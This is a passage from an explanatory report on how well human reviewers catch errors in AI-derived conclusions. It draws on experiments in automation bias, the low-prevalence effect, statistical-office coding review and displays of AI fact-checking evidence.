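For these ten judges the result is about 3.5, even when all ten agree. Using models from different developers, different prompts or different training runs did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. An organisation that replaces its AI reviewer with a more accurate one may therefore get lower m and f but a less independent check.

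Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to accept claims, programs and solutions to mathematics problems. They estimated the *latent* correlation between the models' underlying judgments, before these become a yes or no. It was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. If two reviewers with that latent correlation each miss 40% of errors, their misses have a correlation of about 0.4, and about 26% of errors get past both. When the same model voted several times, the typical latent correlation was 1.00, so asking it again adds almost no information. In their model of majority voting with a latent correlation of 0.6, if each member is right 80% of the time, the majority would still be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of members.

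### When errors are rare

All these formulas treat every error as equally hard to catch, or use an average that holds only while the mix of errors stays the same. They also assume that someone measured m and f on similar cases. Most importantly, the comparison between the two systems assumes that the reviewer has the same m and f when 1% of the conclusions are wrong as when 10% are.

Official statisticians have made a similar assumption. At Statistics Sweden, some clerks turned people's descriptions of their jobs into code numbers, and others checked the codes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, gives a rule of thumb that half the wrong codes survive when the checker can see them. Checking would cut an error rate of 20% to 10%, and one of 10% to 5%. Lyberg therefore recommends giving the original coding to the best clerks and the checking to the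 others. Evaluations had found the proportion of errors caught to be "rather stable". But most error rates in these evaluations were between about 3% and 20%, so they provide little evidence about what happens when errors are much rarer.

Psychologists have studied what happens when errors become rarer by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a mammogram. Missing a target is like accepting a wrong conclusion, and a false alarm is like rejecting a correct one. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people became much less accurate when targets were rare. Many later experiments have confirmed this *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

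Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people remained about as good at telling targets from other objects, but demanded more evidence before reporting a target, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. False alarms usually fall as misses rise, so a reviewer of a very accurate system would probably have a higher m and a lower f than the same person reviewing a poor one.

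Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the mammograms they read in that time showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the inserted cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the m from the session to predict results in the clinic would have given 12 missed cancers in every 100 instead of 30. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew that the session was a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less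 careful. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the effect in trained airport staff.

Researchers disagree about whether rarity makes people overlook what they are looking for. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) showed that many misses were slips. People got used to pressing the "nothing here" button, pressed it too quickly and knew at once that they had made a mistake. When they could correct their last response, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. Hasty responses probably don't explain all of it, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Visual Search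 of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy.

Recent experiments have reproduced the effect and looked for its causes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attributed the extra misses at 10% mainly to wandering attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect by mixing in trials with known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. People improved mostly at finding the kinds of target that appeared in these trials.

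A second opinion can make the results worse if the miss rate, m, is high enough. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's answers usually reduced errors. But in one experiment where only 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, so pooling their answers increased the misses.

The effect may be weaker among reviewers of AI-derived conclusions than among the laboratory participants. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and most reviewers never learn that. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published.

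*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence from outside image search, an experiment in which people who monitored an automated system noticed more of its failures when it failed more often. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that even an ideal checker would behave this way. In Lijo's model, the checker knows how often the AI is wrong and weighs the time spent checking against the harm from missed errors. As the AI improves, the checker spends less time on each draft, so m doubles when p halves. The share of drafts that still contain an error after checking stays the same until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

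Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. They checked 40 short briefs with figures from company filings, 12 of which contained one wrong figure. When the reviewers knew that 30% of the briefs had an error, they caught all 12. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked up no figures in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine errors. The false belief about p raised m from zero to 75%. The AI reviewers' instructions stated explicit costs, so people might not react as strongly.

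Suppose that when the system in the 1,000-conclusion example improves from 10% errors to 1%, the reviewer's m rises from 40% to 70% and f falls from 5% to 2%. The error rate among accepted conclusions is then 0.7%, compared with 0.4% if m and f had not changed. But for yes-or-no questions, the total error rate after review is 2.7% instead of 5.4%, because the reviewer reverses fewer correct answers. A reviewer who rejects less often therefore lets more errors into a database of accepted conclusions but leaves fewer in a list of yes-or-no answers. That list would still be more accurate without review, with an error rate of 1%.

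## How often reviewers accept wrong conclusions and reject right ones

The rates in the last few calculations, where the reviewer missed 40% of errors and rejected 5% of correct conclusions, were invented. To measure m and f, researchers take conclusions they already know to be right or wrong, show them to people, and count how many of each kind people accept and reject. In the experiments below, people accepted between 18% and 80% of the wrong conclusions, depending largely on the kind of error and how the researchers set up the task.

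### Misread digits and misapplied definitions

Beck and colleagues planted several types of error in supposed AI readings of emissions tables and asked people to check the readings. Participants caught most of the misread digits, but fewer than a third of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions.

| Error in the reading | Caught | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digits | 82% | 18% |
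| Value from the wrong cell, for another year or scope | about 77% | about 23% |
| Value that does not meet the definitions | 31% | 69% |

Participants could read the definitions on every screen, but they had to work out for themselves whether a figure met them.

The share of errors that a reviewer accepts (m) therefore depends on the mix of errors that a system makes. If misread digits, wrong years, wrong scopes and misapplied definitions were equally common, these participants would accept about 33% of all errors. If engineers then fixed every type except misapplied definitions, a system that had been wrong 10% of the time would be wrong 2.5% of the time, but reviewers would accept 69% of the remaining errors. Removing three-quarters of the system's errors would therefore only about halve the share of conclusions that are wrong and still pass review, from 3.3% to 1.7%.

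On the seven readings that counted, participants decided correctly about two-thirds of the time. Four of the seven readings were wrong, so rejecting every reading would have scored only about ten percentage points lower. Rejecting correct readings also lowered participants' scores, especially on the BlackBerry table.

The experiment can't show whether the AI's supposed answer misled people, because no group read the tables without seeing that answer. People might have misunderstood the definitions just as often on their own. The overall score also depends on which tables the researchers used. They chose the ten partly by whether earlier reviewers had agreed about them and whether those reviewers had been right.

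### When wrong advice replaces a right answer

To find out whether an AI's answer caused a mistake, researchers need to know what people would have said without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that laboratories need for direct DNA sequencing.

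In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, an expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. These moves corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is the 38 new mistakes as a share of all 560 judgments.

This figure differs from m, which counts only the cases in which the AI was wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of the 560 judgments, for example, the 38 would be 27% of those cases. m would be higher still, because it also includes cases in which the expert was already wrong and the AI agreed.

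Some of the 38 mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens. The estimates also got slightly better, with experts' average error falling from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time. An AI can improve most estimates a little and still push some over a threshold that matters for treatment.

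Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included a separate comparison group without AI. Participants answered seven questions of a kind that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

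In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

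Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers and overrode 7.3% of its right ones. About half of its answers were wrong, and so were about 46% of those participants accepted, so their judgment did very little to filter out errors.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were ones that many people give anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the questions where it was wrong. If it made no difference when they didn't consult it, accuracy when they did must have dropped by about 27 percentage points.

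Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The experiment shows that people adopted the chatbot's answers, but not how closely they examined them. The chatbot gave a short explanation with each answer, and the data don't distinguish people who read it carefully and found it convincing from people who barely read it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

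### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't judge a conclusion can leave it undecided or pass it to an expert, but only if they recognise that they can't judge it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let participants decline. They picked details that people rarely write about online so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

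In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does for many reviewers. When no money was at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without the AI's answer and 1% with it.

Across the groups with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People therefore used the AI for more than the questions they would otherwise have left blank, since that alone would not have reduced their correct answers. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

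This is a serious problem for an organisation that relies on escalation. The conclusions that most need an expert are those the first reviewer can't judge, and a plausible answer on the screen may keep the reviewer from realising they can't judge it. But the participants here were answering trivia questions for small fees, and a reviewer whose job includes escalating doubtful cases might behave differently.

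These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI failed on, and Shaw and Nave instructed their AI to fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the film questions correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest one. Following an AI that is usually right can be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people are as ready to give up answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

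The rates could be higher or lower in ordinary use. Both teams used plausible-sounding wrong answers, and people may reject cruder mistakes more often. But participants also saw so many wrong answers that they had many chances to become suspicious. Reviewers of a good system rarely see errors, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Giving the AI too little weight

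Other experiments suggest that reviewers rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists did improve when they received information about the case that the AI didn't have. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

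The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both were based largely on the same image and were therefore likely to share some mistakes.

Similarly, the people who used a model to help them judge whether statements were lies reversed at least 15% of its correct predictions. Rosbach and colleagues also describe their pathologists as reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether the advice was right or wrong.

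People can accept many of an AI's wrong answers and still trust it too little. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person working alone answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements, they will get 80 questions right on average, compared with 90 if they always followed the AI.

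This person accepts 65% of the AI's wrong answers. The person would make three of the AI's ten errors alone, and gives way on half of the other seven. The person would do better by trusting the AI more, even though an m of 65% looks like blind trust. To decide whether reviewers rely on an AI too much, an organisation has to compare the results of reviewers using the AI with those of the AI alone and the reviewers alone.

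Whether people form their own view first may also matter. In studies of general advice, people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. In Rosbach and colleagues' fitted model, an expert's final estimate rose by 0.44 points for each extra point in the AI's estimate and by 0.55 for each extra point in the expert's own first estimate. These experts had already judged each image once, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question.

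### Failing to see the error

The emissions experiment is strong evidence that reviewers often can't recognise an error. They caught 82% of one type of error but only 31% of another. Their general trust in the AI can't explain that difference, because the same people saw the same kind of screen and believed that the same AI had read every table.

Haste does not seem to be the main cause of these errors, because participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their decision was right or wrong. Saving effort could still explain some of them, since applying a definition takes more work than comparing digits. The many wrong rejections of the BlackBerry figure are harder to explain by laziness or trust, because both would have led people to click "Correct".

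In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher scores on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. For each increase of one standard deviation in score, the odds of following a wrong answer were about a quarter as high. This fits the idea that only some participants could see the errors. But the result is a correlation, and people with higher scores may have differed in other ways too.

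If people can't see an error, urging them to be careful will help little. Teaching them the definitions, or choosing a reviewer who already knows the definitions, should help more.

### Saving effort

Beck and colleagues tested how the effort of objecting affects reviewers by requiring half of their participants to type in the right value whenever they clicked "Incorrect". These participants rejected fewer readings, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid typing. They accepted more wrong readings but also rejected fewer correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raw accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

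Saving effort may be only part of the explanation. Someone who has to enter a better number must look for one, and in doing so may discover that the AI's number was right.

Which of the two effects is larger depends on p. If only 10% of the readings had been wrong, the same changes in m and f would have raised accuracy, although more wrong figures would still have entered the database. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the readings and another supply the corrections, so that objecting creates no extra work for the first group.

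Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, although it should have helped if people accept errors mainly to save effort. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best on tables they did not understand.

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect. In their second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. For the questions on which people consulted the chatbot, the table gives m, the share of wrong answers they accepted, and f, the share of right answers they rejected. The last column gives (1 − f) / m, the factor by which to multiply the odds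 that an answer is right once someone has accepted it.

| Condition | Wrong answers followed (m) | Right answers overridden (f) | (1 − f) / m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 1.16 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% | 1.08 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 72.3% | 32.6% | 0.93 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% | 1.10 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% | 1.60 |

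People given a bonus and feedback followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. In the other conditions, people followed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so a person's acceptance was almost no indication of whether the answer was right.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which both motivates people and tells them how often the chatbot is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues used money alone, adding $0.10 for each correct answer and subtracting $0.10 for each wrong one. When they reminded people of this before every question, those with access to the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2%, while people without the AI declined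 41%. People with the AI still gave far more wrong answers than people without it.

Time pressure has not consistently made people rely more on AI. Shaw and Nave's participants followed about as many wrong AI answers with a time limit as without one. Pathologists gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight when they had ten seconds per image than when they had unlimited time, but they changed the same number of correct judgments to wrong ones, 19 out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it.

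### Trusting the source

In the emissions task, participants who viewed AI more favourably tended to accept more wrong readings. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier, presenting the survey as unrelated. Sceptics rejected more correct readings, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

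The sceptics' advantage also depends on how accurate the system is. If it is very accurate, sceptical reviewers might let fewer wrong figures into a database but make less accurate decisions overall.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In their first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Both findings are correlations, and people who trust AI might also be less careful in general or know less about the subject.

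Beck and colleagues also tried to change people's trust during the task. The first three readings were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the other half. This had no clear effect on the next seven decisions. People may have judged each table separately, or some may not have noticed the early errors. Participants in a study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey did turn away from a model after it made mistakes, but they had been shown how its forecasts turned out.

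A good way to test trust is to keep the conclusion the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh, while others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

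The checklist largely rules out the explanation that people couldn't see the error. Even so, in the harsh case the teachers' grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away when it supposedly came from an AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap with a human label, so most of the gap was there without the AI label.

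In the lenient case the label made no significant difference. The average gap was 1.9 points for a colleague's grade and 1.8 for an AI's, both larger than in the harsh case. Press reports that teachers corrected lenient errors equally well refer only to the comparison between the two labels. The estimate of the label's effect is imprecise, and an effect as large as the one in the harsh case remains possible. A joint analysis of both cases gives stronger evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between them.

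The experiment measured the effect of a label on a single grade. It had no group that graded the work without a proposed grade, so it can't show how much the proposed 5 itself influenced people. Some teachers may also have thought the work deserved a different grade from the one the checklist implied.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers leave an AI's harsh grade alone because the harshness makes the AI seem competent. In their statistical analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for most of the label's effect when the grade is harsh. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether or not the grade was harsh, though the difference was smaller when it was. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying that choice.

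Megalokonomou said of the teachers that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Sceptics did catch more errors in the emissions experiment, but the two results are compatible because Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, while Goulas and colleagues compared two labels across similar groups of teachers. A teacher may think that an AI shouldn't grade students at all, yet still assume that a low mark from one means there is a mistake in the work.

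## Showing or hiding the AI's answer

Most reviewers in these experiments saw the AI's answer before they had one of their own, which is called *dependent review*. In *independent review*, the reviewer works without seeing the AI's answer. Intermediate arrangements can show the AI's sources without its verdict, or hide its answer until the reviewer has entered their own.

Long before language models existed, statistical offices had to decide whether to show a coder's answer to the person checking it. Coders are the clerks who turn written descriptions of people's jobs into code numbers.

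### Half the errors on an easy question, a third on a hard one

Until the late 1960s, Statistics Sweden largely assumed that a checker should see the original code. Results from the US Census Bureau then raised doubts, and in 1967 the Swedish office ran a test, which Lyberg describes, on forms from its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently coded samples of the forms. A code counted as correct if at least two of them chose it, and an expert decided if all three differed. The researchers compared the correct code with the original code and with the code after review.

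Each person's relationship to the head of the household was easy to code. In one sample the original coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and review cut these to 9, a reduction of 53%. The person's industry, which needed a three-digit code, was much harder. The original coders made 80 errors in 548 cases, and review cut these to 53, a reduction of only 34%. Even the three skilled coders all agreed on the industry in only 86% of cases.

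These are net figures. A reviewer who corrected 30 industry codes and made 3 correct ones wrong would also have reduced the total from 80 to 53, so the counts don't give m (the share of wrong answers accepted) directly. The standard was also strict, because a code could count as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders had chosen it. Lyberg thinks the figures probably understate how well dependent review worked.

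Lyberg argues that seeing the original code influenced the reviewer's judgment. That is plausible, but reviewers who find industry codes hard would also make mistakes on their own. The test can't separate influence from lack of knowledge, because no ordinary reviewers coded the same forms without seeing the original codes.

### Errors that leave nothing on the screen

Dependent review has another weakness when the first answer is a list, because a missing entry gives the reviewer nothing to reject.

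Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, tested this with lists of addresses. Survey organisations in the United States often give field workers an existing list of an area's homes to correct as they walk or drive around it. For 49 areas, Eckman secretly removed 556 homes from the lists and added 421 false ones. Some additions were quite plausible, such as a fourth flat in a building with three. The field workers tended to leave both kinds of error in place. In an earlier, smaller study by Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, field workers confirmed 17% of the false entries, and removing a real home from the list made it 13 percentage points less likely to appear on the corrected one.

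Several of the field workers told Eckman that they sometimes could not get into a building or could not tell where the area ended. A few said that in such cases all they could do was trust the list. They had no better information, but the corrected list did not show which entries they had checked and which they had taken on trust.

Likewise, a reviewer who searches a company report without the model's list has a chance of finding the emission values that GPT-4 missed.

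### A partial counterexample from death certificates

Dependent review did much better in an American study. Coders at the National Center for Health Statistics turned the medical conditions on death certificates into numerical codes, and the centre wanted to find the best way to measure their error rate. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) compared several procedures on the same 8,973 certificates.

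| Procedure | Estimated error rate of the original coders |
|---|---|
| An expert codes every certificate without seeing other codes (best estimate) | 4.27% |
| Three coders work independently and the majority decides | 3.75% |
| A reviewer sees the original codes | 3.67% |
| Two coders work independently and an expert settles their differences | 3.05% |

The dependent reviewers came within a tenth of a percentage point of the three independent coders. The procedure with two coders did worst because any error both made went unnoticed.

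But the dependent reviewers' total was more accurate than their individual decisions. They missed 369 of the original coders' 1,180 errors and marked 357 correct codes as wrong. These mistakes almost cancelled out, so the reviewers reported 1,168 errors, or 4.24%. Harris and French lowered this to 3.67% because reviewers in normal practice could change an ambiguous code without counting it as an error.

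In the terms used for AI-derived conclusions, m, the share of errors missed, was 31%, and f, the share of correct answers rejected, was about 1.3%. Such reviewers could be good enough for an office that only wants to know its error rate, but if the office adopted all their changes, its records would still contain at least 726 errors, because the reviewers missed 369 and introduced 357.

The reviewers also worked under unusually good conditions. They were among the best coders in the unit, they knew that researchers would analyse their work, and they had no deadline. In 1973, when dependent review was routine, coders earned cash awards for high output, and a reviewer had to retype only the records they changed. The estimated error rate rose from 2.5% that year to 3.2% in 1974, when the centre switched to three independent coders but kept almost the same staff and instructions. Most of the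 rise therefore probably came from errors that the earlier reviewers had let through.

Harris and French doubt that an office could keep up the better conditions in daily work. The best coders are more useful doing the original coding than reviewing it. Offices also tend to use dependent review to save time, so it would be odd to plan on giving reviewers plenty of it. And if reviewers are to expect someone to check their work, the office has to pay for the checking.

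The study also includes a cleaner test of how seeing an answer affects checking. Six experts each checked ten batches of certificates. In five batches they saw the codes of the original coder and one other coder, and in the other five they saw no codes. After a correction for the experts' own mistakes, the original coders' estimated error rate was 3.60% when the experts could see the codes and 4.27% when they could not. The experts were the best people in the unit and were under scrutiny, yet they found about a sixth fewer errors when they could see the codes.

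Seeing the codes may also have helped the experts. They made errors in an estimated 0.56% of codes when they could see other people's work, compared with 1.26% when they could not. The way Harris and French counted these errors favoured the experts who saw the codes, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, seeing a second answer can remind reviewers of something they would have overlooked.

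### The cost of a second answer

Hiding the first answer was harder on paper forms. An office could mask the code after each coder had finished, copy the forms, or have coders write on separate sheets. Software can easily hide an AI's answer, but an independent reviewer, who doesn't see it, still has to do the whole task. To check a figure of 533 tonnes, that reviewer has to find the right table in a report of a hundred pages or more, while a dependent reviewer, who sees the AI's answer, looks at one cell of the table.

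Dependent review of the 1965 Swedish census cost a little over 20% as much as the original coding, although for some of the forms reviewers checked only a sample. Coding everything again would have cost roughly 100%. An office can limit the expense of independent review by bringing in a third coder only when the first two disagree. If they agree on 90 of 100 forms, this takes 210 codings instead of 300. Cost still kept Statistics Sweden from using independent review throughout its 1970 census. Independent review also delays feedback, so it can take longer to notice that a coder's work is getting worse. Nevertheless, by 1986 Statistics Sweden had more or less replaced dependent review with independent review.

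When an AI system supplies the first answer, one person has to answer all 100 questions, and a second person answers only the ten on which the first person and the AI disagree. That is still far more work than glancing at 100 answers, so many organisations will want to reserve independent review for the conclusions that matter most.

Independent coders can agree and still be wrong. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which an expert judged the majority's code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A second opinion also helps less when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

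### When two coders outvote a correct third

With three coders, the majority usually wins. Lyberg gives an example of how this can punish the most careful coder. Suppose the instructions tell coders to enter 111 for one diagnosis, and a later instruction tells them to change 111 to 123 if the certificate also lists a second diagnosis. On a certificate that lists both, two coders who don't know about the later instruction will enter 111. The third, who does know, enters 123, is outvoted, and gets an error on their record.

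Harris and French measured how often this happens. Their three original coders split two to one in 2,556 cases. An expert who had not seen their codes sided only with the majority in 74.0% of these cases and only with the outvoted coder in 17.6%. The expert accepted both answers in another 5.8%, so nearly one in four outvoted answers was acceptable. Among certificates that at least one expert found ambiguous, the share was about two in five.

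The quality of the coders mattered less than one might expect. When two coders outvoted a good one, the expert agreed with only the outvoted coder in 16% of cases if the other two were also good, and in 27% if they were poor. Good coders were sometimes right when outvoted, but even two poor coders who agreed were usually right.

This did little harm to the accuracy of the whole dataset, because all three coders agreed in about 90% of cases and the majority was right in about 98% of all cases. It matters more if an organisation uses the votes to decide which individual answers to change, because a majority can reject a correct answer. In the emissions experiment, for example, only 21% of participants accepted the correct BlackBerry figure. If three such people had voted independently, they would have rejected it about 89% of the time. A split vote is better used as a signal to bring in someone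 who knows the relevant rule.

### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind tested a range of displays between full disclosure and none. As *Human-AI Complementarity* describes, the researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's AI model, had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then built a separate AI fact-checker, which worked in five steps:

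1. It split the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searched the web for each claim.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotations, which a program checked against the search results word for word.
4. It explained how the quotations bore on each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The fact-checker repeated this process 50 times for each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one among the runs that followed the required format, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict.

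The steps produce separate pieces of output, so the researchers could show people some pieces and hide the rest. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI. Eight saw different selections from its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web. The participants were online workers, not trained fact-checkers.

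The groups rated only the 611 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The main analysis covers the 280 of these on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI's accuracy on those 280 was only 60.5%.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
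| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is not a reported figure but follows from the other numbers in its row.

People who saw the search results and quotations were more accurate than people without help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally well, and the 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. No other display produced both results. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people even more accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong.

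Each sentence had only two possible labels, so when a person and the AI were both wrong, they had usually given the same answer. By that measure, seeing the quotations kept m at around 36% to 39% and lowered f from 29% to 21%. Seeing everything lowered f further, to 14%, but raised m to about 55%.

The likely reason is that an AI can find the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose it finds a page stating that a bridge opened in 1932, but labels the sentence "The bridge opened in the early 1930s" inaccurate. A person who sees only the quotation will probably judge the sentence correctly, while someone who also sees the AI's argument and verdict has to notice the mistake and overrule it. The DeepMind researchers suggest this explanation, but their study does not confirm it, because they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not check how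 good the evidence was.

Selecting the evidence seems to matter. People who saw the search results without the chosen quotations were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as people without help, and they took longer than any other group. Perhaps they had too much to read.

People did no better with the debate display, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. It did not mislead them when the AI's verdict was wrong, but it did not help them when the verdict was right. This was a weak test of debate as a method, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one.

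### Warnings, confidence scores and bare verdicts

People who saw the full output in DeepMind's displays still followed its mistakes, despite repeated warnings. A notice warned that the information could be misleading, each verdict was labelled "could be incorrect", and the instructions were to be critical.

Showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem either. The display labelled a confidence of 65% as "low", so people who saw it had a warning on all 280 sentences that the AI was unsure. When the AI was wrong, both the group that saw everything and the group that saw only the verdict and the confidence score still did significantly worse than people without help. One possible reason is that people who find a sentence hard to judge may see even a 60% chance of being right as better than their own.

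The group that saw only a verdict, with no score or explanation, also did worse when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. A bare verdict may still do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Before choosing, they saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82% and 46%. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

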